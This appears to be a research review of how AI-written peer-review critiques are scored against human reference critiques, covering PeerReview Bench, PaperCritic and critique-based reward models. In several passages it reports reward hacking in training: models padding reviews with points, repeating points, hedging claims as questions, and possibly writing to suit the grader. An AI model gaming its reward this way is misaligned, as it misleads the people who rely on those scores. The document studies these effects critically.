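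- Pair rate = recovery ÷ number of points in the other review

With 8.8 points per human review, a recovery of 25.8 per cent gives a pair rate of 2.9 per cent, close to the reported 3.4. Two AI reviews with the same recovery but 4.2 points each would have a pair rate of 6.1 per cent. The shorter length of AI reviews therefore accounts for roughly a doubling of the pair rate, and the remaining gap is about threefold.

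The correction for GPT-5.4's errors also widens the gap between humans and AIs. Before the correction, the pair rates were 6.0 per cent for humans and 20.7 per cent for AIs. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4 wrongly matches 3.2 per cent of unrelated pairs. That figure is based on three mistakes, and none of the 164 test pairs compared two human reviewers. The true human rate could plausibly be from 0 to 7.7 per cent.

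Still, the AI reviewers clearly resemble one another more than the human reviewers do. On the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, 11.5 of the 25.8 human points per paper were unique to one reviewer, compared with 3.1 of the 12.7 AI points. The models had identical instructions, including the same criteria in the same order of priority, which probably made them more alike. But *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper that compares human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 conference submissions, also describes a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviewers agree too much with one another.

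### One expert scored against another

If a benchmark scored one of these human reviewers using another as the reference, the recall would be about 26 per cent. Liang and colleagues found 29 per cent for the same family of journals, using different papers and a different model to match the points.

The scientists' ratings show that weak criticism doesn't explain this low score. Averaged over both directions, recovery equals matched precision, so about a quarter of a reviewer's points match another reviewer's. But about 90 per cent of the points by both the best and the worst human reviewers were correct. Judged precision, which counts every correct point, is therefore about 65 percentage points higher than matched precision. Nearly all of that difference must come from correct points with no match, so about two-thirds of a typical expert's points are correct but absent from a given colleague's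 review.

A model that scores 26 per cent against one reviewer could therefore be as good as another expert, or much worse.

These figures apply to papers that the journals eventually published. Reviewers may agree more about manuscripts with fatal flaws, but the study included no rejected papers, so it could not test this.

### AI points that no human made

Even with all of a paper's human reviews as the reference, 26 per cent of the AI reviewers' points had no match. (The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 15.9 to 34.5 per cent.) Matched precision would treat them all as errors, but the scientists' ratings show that most were sound:

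| | Matched a human point | No human match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.4% | 81.8% |
| Significant, if correct | 63.5% | 57.6% |
| Fully positive | 54.8% | 48.1% |

The unmatched points were correct almost as often as the matched ones, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.23). They were a little less likely to be significant. Matching therefore gives some information about a point's importance but hardly any about whether it is true. GPT-5.4's matching errors put some points in the wrong group, so the real differences may be somewhat larger.

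A match doesn't guarantee a good point, since the scientists also rejected about 16 per cent of the matched points in the table. If we apply the table's rates to all the AI points, about 21 per cent were correct but would earn no credit, and about 12 per cent would earn credit although a scientist had judged them incorrect. Matching would therefore misclassify about a third of the points. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, matched precision would be 74 per cent, only 10 percentage points below the share of correct points, which would be about 84 per cent.

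For example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper about using neural networks to calculate the behaviour of electrons in solids. It read the submitted code and noticed that the paper's equation and its algorithm described the central formula differently, so readers could not tell which version the researchers had used. No other reviewer raised this. The scientist who rated the point was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long. A reference made from human reviews will tend to lack points like this.

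Other AI points deserve to be rejected. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript describes the correction and gives its equation. GPT-5.2 correctly noted that a particle physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, but the rater explained that the experiment's teams at CERN keep that material internal and nobody expects them to publish it.

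All three points would score zero if none of them appeared in the reference. Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' comments into 16 kinds of AI weakness, and an overlap score would reveal few of them. The most common were ignorance of a field's norms (54 of 260 comments), excessive demands (46) and claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37). The researchers describe these as weaknesses that human reviewers don't share, but the tally covers only comments about AI reviews, so it can't establish how human reviewers compare.

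### When a model writes the reference

The pair rates also suggest that if an AI review were the reference, as in benchmarks where a model drafts the reference critiques, a point by a different AI would get about four times as many matches as a point by a human expert. On average, a different AI's point had a 20.9 per cent chance of matching any given point in an AI review, compared with 5.1 per cent for a human's point. The reference is equally long in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference.

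This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues did not score anyone against an AI reference. If it holds, an AI-written reference would favour models over people even when the people's criticisms were just as sound. That would also fit the low marks for human critiques in CriticEval, where GPT-4 drafted the references. But CriticEval uses different tasks, people edited its references, and its grader gives one mark to the whole critique, so the effect there could be quite different in size.

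The inference covers models from different companies, so it is broader than a suspicion that GPT-4 favours its own output. If models in general identify the same faults, replacing the grader or the drafting model with a competitor's model would remove only part of the problem.

### PeerReview Bench

Expert ratings are too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues used them to build an automatic test called PeerReview Bench. It includes 78 of the 82 rated papers, leaving out four because none of their human-written points were rated fully positive.

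The reference for each paper contains the fully positive points from all its human reviewers, 10 points on average. This filter removes wrong and trivial points. Kim and colleagues say that two scientists had to rate each reference point fully positive, but only 27 papers had two raters, so for most papers one scientist's opinion must have decided. They kept duplicates on purpose, so a concern that several reviewers raised counts more than once.

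Scoring a new review takes two judgements, which F1 then combines:

- **Precision:** A judge model with access to the paper and its code decides whether each of the critic's points is correct, significant and well supported. The share that passes is the precision.
- **Recall:** GPT-5.4 decides which reference points the critic also made.

A new model will make points that no expert has rated, and the judge model has to assess those by itself. A valid point that matches nothing in the reference critiques therefore raises precision but can't raise recall. Ryu and colleagues used the same combination of judged precision and reference recall. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, instead uses matched precision. GPT-5.2's discovery about the neural network paper would lower that score.

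PeerReview Bench's reference could have been more complete. The scientists had already rated about 1,000 AI points, and by the rates above, about an eighth of these were fully positive and had no human match. The benchmark leaves them out, so a new model that finds the same faults gets no recall credit for them. Adding them would have required no new ratings, but it would have favored models similar to the three that wrote them.

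The table shows some of the results, with the experts' ratings from the main study for comparison:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully positive according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | Not rated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% | Not rated |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 60.0% |
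| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | Not rated |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 points | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% | Not rated |

The last two rows show the same model with different limits on the number of points. The higher limit raised F1 by 17 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and the best model under the five-point limit. A score in the forties may therefore depend more on the limit than on the critic.

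Kim and colleagues write that a substantial gap remains between these scores and the human ceiling, but they did not score any human reviewers on the benchmark. They could score each reviewer against a reference that leaves out that reviewer's own points. GPT-5.4's recall of 26.6 per cent is about the same as the share of one reviewer's points that another also raises, which suggests that human scores would be well below 100. The comparison is rough because the references differ.

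### How good is the judge model?

Precision on PeerReview Bench should match the experts' fully positive rates, since both use the same three criteria. The two nearly match for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the judge's figure is 22 percentage points higher than the experts' for Claude Opus 4.5 and 29 higher for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini is therefore 10 percentage points in the experts' ratings and 36 in the judge's. The models probably wrote new reviews for the benchmark, so the judge and the experts may have rated different review points, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

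Kim and colleagues don't say which model was the judge for these scores. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, and used GPT-5.4 in a related experiment. They warn that precision should be interpreted with caution when the judge and the critic come from the same model family.

The case for using a judge model rests on its agreement with the experts. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert on whether a point was correct 87.9 per cent of the time, and the second expert agreed with the first 85.8 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts called about 89 per cent of these points correct, so a judge that called every point correct would have agreed with them about as often.

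GPT-5.4 can spot some wrong criticisms. It rejected 23 of the 36 points that both experts had rejected, and only 41 of the 743 that both had accepted. AI reviewers wrote ten of the 13 bad points that GPT-5.4 accepted. In one of those ten, Gemini 3.0 Pro claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible and named a real statistical problem. Both experts rejected the claim because the paper's method deals with that problem.

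The full test, which includes significance and evidence, is harder. On the 53 papers with complete sets of reviews, GPT-5.4 removed every point that it judged not fully positive. From the published counts before and after, we can calculate what it kept:

| Points | Kept, of those the experts rated fully positive | Kept, of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' | 58% | 36% |
| AI reviewers' | 79% | 67% |

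A perfect judge would keep 100 per cent in the first column and none in the second. GPT-5.4 kept two-thirds of the AI points that the experts had failed, so it barely separated good AI points from bad ones. It was also much stricter with points written by people. Kim and colleagues found that when it made mistakes, it penalised human reviewers for informal or vague wording and tended to accept AI points with precise technical language.

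The judge models disagree with the experts about significance partly because the experts often disagree with one another, and no judge can match inconsistent labels. But the three judge models agreed with one another about significance far more than with the experts, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. PeerReview Bench assumes that a model can recognise good points, instead of assuming that unmatched points are wrong. This makes AI critics' scores too high, and inflates some models' scores more than others.

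### Replies and later work

Nobody seems to have repeated the study yet. The peer-review newsletter Scalene (2026) praised it a few weeks after it appeared but did not test its results. *PremiseCheck* (2026), which is about automatic fact-checking of reviews, reuses the scientists' correctness labels as test data, so any errors in the labels will carry over into its tests.

The closest thing to an independent check uses a different method, comparing pairs of reviews. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes the study, by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, who run a paid review service for academics. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had a Claude Opus model review the same papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review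 87 per cent of the time.

This is a better result for AI than the 48.6 per cent of cases in which GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human, partly because King and Worthington compared the AI with one reviewer rather than the best of up to three. The human judgements also cover only ten pairs. The editors chose between whole reviews, so their preferences don't show how many of the AI's points were correct.

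## Training experiments that reward matching a reference

A model trained on a score can learn bad habits even if the score ranks existing critiques sensibly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several critiques of the same work, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes critiques like the higher-reward ones more likely.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes two habits that a model learned when it was rewarded for matching human critiques. The model's task was to compare two answers to a question, criticise both and choose the better one. When the reward was recall of the points in a human critique, the model learned to write far too many points, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. When the reward was F1, the model began repeating the same point late in a longer run, so the researchers told the grader to check for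 repetition before scoring anything. Models that never trained on these scores would probably do neither, so an ordinary benchmark might not expose the scores' weaknesses.

### The references behind PaperCritic

Ryu and colleagues took PaperCritic's references from PaperSound-23K, their dataset of 23,215 human and AI review points. GPT-5.4 judged 27.1 per cent of the points both sound and substantive, and only those serve as references. It judged another 27.9 per cent sound but not substantive, and the remaining 45.0 per cent were not judged sound.

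GPT-5.4 agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but agreement was only moderate in both cases. Three doctoral students rated 226 of the points. The correlation between GPT-5.4's verdicts and each student's averaged 0.624, compared with 0.597 between pairs of students.

GPT-5.2 wrote 38 per cent of all the points but 73 per cent of the references, so a model that learns to match the references is mostly learning to match GPT-5.2. Just over half of its points passed GPT-5.4's vetting, compared with about 12 per cent of the human points. GPT-5.2 may have written better criticism of the kind the dataset was meant to collect. But GPT-5.4 may also have favoured AI points, since in Kim and colleagues' study it was much stricter with human points than with AI points that experts had rated the same way. The students' agreement figures can't rule out this bias because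 they cover human and AI points together.

### What each part of the reward pays for

PaperCritic is based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It was trained first to imitate the references and then with reinforcement learning. Judge models checked each point in its reviews for soundness and substance, which gave the judged precision. A matcher model identified which references the review covered, which gave the recall. To match a reference, a point had to make essentially the same criticism and be at least as specific. The reward for the whole review was the F1 of judged precision and recall, as in PeerReview Bench.

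Ryu and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the reward and retrained the model. GPT-5.4 graded the results on 100 test papers. The figures are averages over papers, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Reward during training | Judged precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No check for substance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |
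| Precision counted by matching | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
| No check for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No matcher | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |

Without the matcher, the reward measured only precision. Precision rose to 65.0 per cent, but the reviews covered only about a tenth of the references. Rewarding matches to the references was useful because it led the model to look beyond a few safe remarks.

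Without the soundness check, recall was the highest in the table, although 87 per cent of the points failed. The grader counted at most eight points per review, so only about one per review passed, yet the review covered roughly three of the six or so references. One good point can cover several overlapping references, but some false points probably matched true references. Suppose a critic wrote that the school report has no comparison group because half the pupils dropped out. A lenient matcher would accept this as the reviewer's point about the comparison group, even though the report mentions no dropouts.

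Ryu and colleagues caution that a point that matches nothing in the reference is not necessarily wrong. When matching was also used to measure precision, such points lowered the model's reward, and its judged precision was less than half that of the version trained with the full reward.

That comparison is not quite fair, because the test also uses judged precision, so the model with the full reward trained on nearly the same measure used to test it. GPT-5.4, which graded the test, had also supplied the training examples for the soundness judge. Recall is a fairer comparison, since both versions trained to raise it. The version that earned credit only by matching covered 47.5 per cent of the references, slightly fewer than the 51.4 per cent covered by the version that also earned credit for unmatched points. Rewarding only matches therefore didn't produce more of them, though each figure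 comes from a single training run.

Human judges would have been a more independent test, but the seven experts who compared reviews did not see any from the version trained on matching. Each compared a PaperCritic review with one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the two were equally good, at least five of the seven would prefer PaperCritic's by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

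Tests on other people's references give somewhat better evidence that PaperCritic learned more than just GPT-5.2's preferences. On 50 papers from PeerReview Bench, where people wrote the references and scientists approved them, recall rose from 30.0 per cent for the untrained model to 49.7 per cent, and judged precision rose from 34.0 to 76.3 per cent. On *SWE-PRBench*, recall of engineers' comments rose from 8.9 to 17.0 per cent. Precision there counted only comments that matched a human one, and it rose only from 7.7 to 8.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 graded all of these tests too.

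Training also changed PaperCritic's style. None of its points contained "can you" after the imitation stage, but 71.9 per cent did after reinforcement learning, usually in a request for evidence. These points passed the soundness check 15.5 percentage points more often than the others and matched references 6.0 percentage points more often. A question asserts little, so it's hard to get wrong. Asking for missing evidence is a normal part of reviewing, but PaperCritic phrases so many of its criticisms this way that it has probably also learned to avoid the risk of making a claim.

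### The same references with another grader

Ryu and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader. The task and the reference points stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Gemini | Precision, GPT-5.4 | Precision, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.8 | 54.2 | 29.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| PaperCritic | 51.4 | 50.3 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

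Claude Opus 5's recall fell by about 20 percentage points, a quarter of its original figure, and DeepSeek's fell by more than a third. PaperCritic's recall barely fell, and it overtook DeepSeek's. PaperCritic had the highest F1 with both graders, and its lead over DeepSeek grew from 5.8 percentage points with GPT-5.4 to 11.1 with the other grader. The 5.8-point lead could have been due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6).

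Small differences between matchers can have large effects on recall because a reference counts as covered if any point in the review matches it. Suppose a review has eight points and none of them really matches a particular reference. If the matcher wrongly accepts a share p of such pairs, then:

- Chance of a false "covered" = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

If a matcher wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, a critic that found nothing in the reference would get a recall of 8 per cent. If it wrongly matches 4 per cent, the recall would be 28 per cent. Two matchers that differ on only three unrelated pairs in a hundred could therefore report recalls 20 points apart for the same critic. At the 3.2 per cent error rate that Kim and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, the recall would be 23 per cent.

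A more lenient matcher should have raised PaperCritic's recall too, so leniency alone can't explain the results in the table. PaperCritic had trained against a third matcher, Qwen3.6-35B, and may have learned to write points that any matcher would recognise, while the larger models' points were often borderline. If so, part of its gain came from writing more clearly and part from writing to suit the grader. Length doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 5's points were about as long as PaperCritic's.

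Neither grader gives the true recall. Ryu and colleagues checked the quality labels against human judgments, but they chose the training matcher for its agreement with GPT-5.4. They also describe the leading models' reviews as nearly identical to the references but with unsupported claims added, which is hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 5's recall of 54 per cent when Gemini is the grader. Precision varied less between the graders, but two model judges can agree and still differ from experts, as they did on significance in Kim and colleagues' study.

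### Reward models that learn from human critiques

Some of the reward models used to train chatbots compare two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. If a model is rewarded only for choosing correctly, a guess earns the reward half the time, regardless of the critique. Two studies in 2026 added a reward for resembling a human critique. Both took the human critiques from HelpSteer3, a public collection of answer pairs with human preferences and written reasons.

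*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) uses GPT-5-mini to extract the decisive arguments from the human critique and the model's critique, match them and calculate F1. A correct choice earns 1 point, and the model gets a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. If the human critique names a fatal error, the grader counts only that error as the reference. A model critique that names that error and one other decisive fault has an F1 of 0.67 and gets the bonus. If it names two others, F1 is exactly 0.5 and the model gets no bonus, even if both are real.

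The researchers chose this measure after a test on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini matched their labels on 42 critiques when it compared arguments with the human critique, and on 24 when it judged the critiques unaided. GPT-4o-mini, unaided, matched only 13. This is so far below half that most of the critiques probably had the same label, and if so, giving every critique that label would also have scored well. The human reference still helped GPT-5-mini a lot, but the sample is too small, and perhaps too unbalanced, to estimate the size of the benefit in general.

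The paper also reports that 20 to 30 per cent of leading models' correct choices came with flawed critiques. "Flawed" here means unlike the human critique, so some of these critiques may have given other good reasons.

Adding the bonus raised the smaller RM-NLHF model's average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 per cent. (The paper reports 64.8, but its seven scores average 63.4.) When the researchers also gave the bonus for wrong choices, accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent. They also trained two chatbots, one using the reward model trained with the bonus and the other using a reward model trained without it. Four judge models preferred the first chatbot's answers in 52 per cent of comparisons and the second's in 39 per cent. This is good evidence that the bonus did more than teach the model to sound like HelpSteer3's annotators.

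Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques less directly. One model learns from them to write a rubric of up to five keypoints for each pair of answers. Another model marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under training. With m, u and e as the counts of the three labels, the reward is:

- Keypoint-F1 = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

EnGRICH's reward penalizes a misstated keypoint more than a missing one and does not penalize points outside the rubric. This is close to rewarding recall, which had led the RM-NLHF model to write too many points. EnGRICH's critiques stayed about as long as those of the rival models, perhaps because of the penalty for misstated keypoints or because training lasted only one pass through the data.

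Li and colleagues test the finished critiques with the usual one-to-one F1 instead, but allow partial credit for near matches:

- F1 = 2M ÷ (a + h)

Here a is the number of claims in the model's critique, h is the number in the human reference, and M is the total credit for matched pairs, each worth between 0 and 1. So the test penalises sound points that are not in the reference, while the training reward ignored them.

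Both studies compare a critique with one human reference per pair of answers. Several people may have contributed to that reference, since HelpSteer3's preference labels come from majority votes, but neither scoring formula separates their reasons. The reference is therefore as likely as a single reviewer's list to omit a good reason that the model noticed.

Li and colleagues also trained RM-NLHF themselves, along with a version rewarded only for correct choices. The table shows average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks.

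| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct choices only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

RM-NLHF's bonus made almost no difference in this rerun. The rerun doesn't refute the original result, because it used different base models and 12,000 pairs with human critiques, compared with about 36,000 in the original. It also comes from the team behind a competing method. But it suggests that the benefit of direct matching is small and depends on the setting.

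EnGRICH raised accuracy by about three percentage points over the reward for correct choices, but in its ablations, resemblance to the human critiques explained only part of the gain. These figures are for Gemma3-12B, and the averages are calculated from the seven published scores. Without the Keypoint-F1 reward, accuracy fell from 70.3 to 68.2 per cent and F1 against the human critiques fell from 19.4 to 15.0. In another version, the rubric writer learned from the human critiques and then stayed fixed. Its F1 was higher, at 16.4, but its accuracy was only 66.7 per cent, slightly below the 67.4 per cent of the model that saw no human critiques.

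In the full method, the rubric writer keeps learning during training. It is rewarded more when its rubric gives higher scores to critiques that reached the correct choice than to those that reached the wrong one. This favours keypoints that separate good judgements from bad ones, whether or not a human annotator wrote them down.

### When resemblance helps and when it harms

The three rewards treat a sound point outside the reference differently:

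| | PaperCritic | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Vetted points from human reviewers and GPT-5.2 | Decisive arguments in the human critique | Keypoints by a model that learned from human critiques |
| Sound point outside it | Raises the reward if substantive | Can forfeit the bonus | No effect |
| Check outside the reference | Judge models read the paper | Known preferred answer | Known preferred answer |

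Rewarding resemblance to a reference helped most when it made a critic look for more faults and a separate check determined what counted as correct. PaperCritic covered only a tenth of the references without a matcher, and it filled its reviews with false points without a soundness check. For the reward models, the separate check was the preferred answer, and RM-NLHF did worse when the bonus no longer depended on that answer.

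The number of valid points a critique could make probably matters too. Two answers to a question often differ in one or two decisive ways, so a human critique may cover most of what matters, and a model that gives different reasons is more likely to be wrong. A research paper can have dozens of weaknesses, and any one reviewer misses most of them. This would explain why matched precision did little harm in RM-NLHF and a lot in PaperCritic. But the studies also differ in their models, data and graders, and none varied only the number of valid points.

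Training models to imitate the text of human critiques was riskier than rewarding them for matching the critiques' content. In EnGRICH's tests, imitation lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy but raised Gemma3-12B's. PaperCritic's imitation stage improved reviews of machine-learning papers but reduced F1 on *SWE-PRBench* from 7.2 to 1.5 and on a legal contract test from 13.8 to 8.9. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores above their starting points.

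Matched precision can still be the better choice if the available judge is poor. Ryu and colleagues trained one version of PaperCritic with a soundness judge that had not learned from GPT-5.4 and whose verdicts barely correlated with GPT-5.4's. That version had an F1 of 19.7, lower than the 25.7 from training with matched precision. Training with the better judge gave an F1 of 45.1, although that judge's correlation with GPT-5.4 was still only 0.407.
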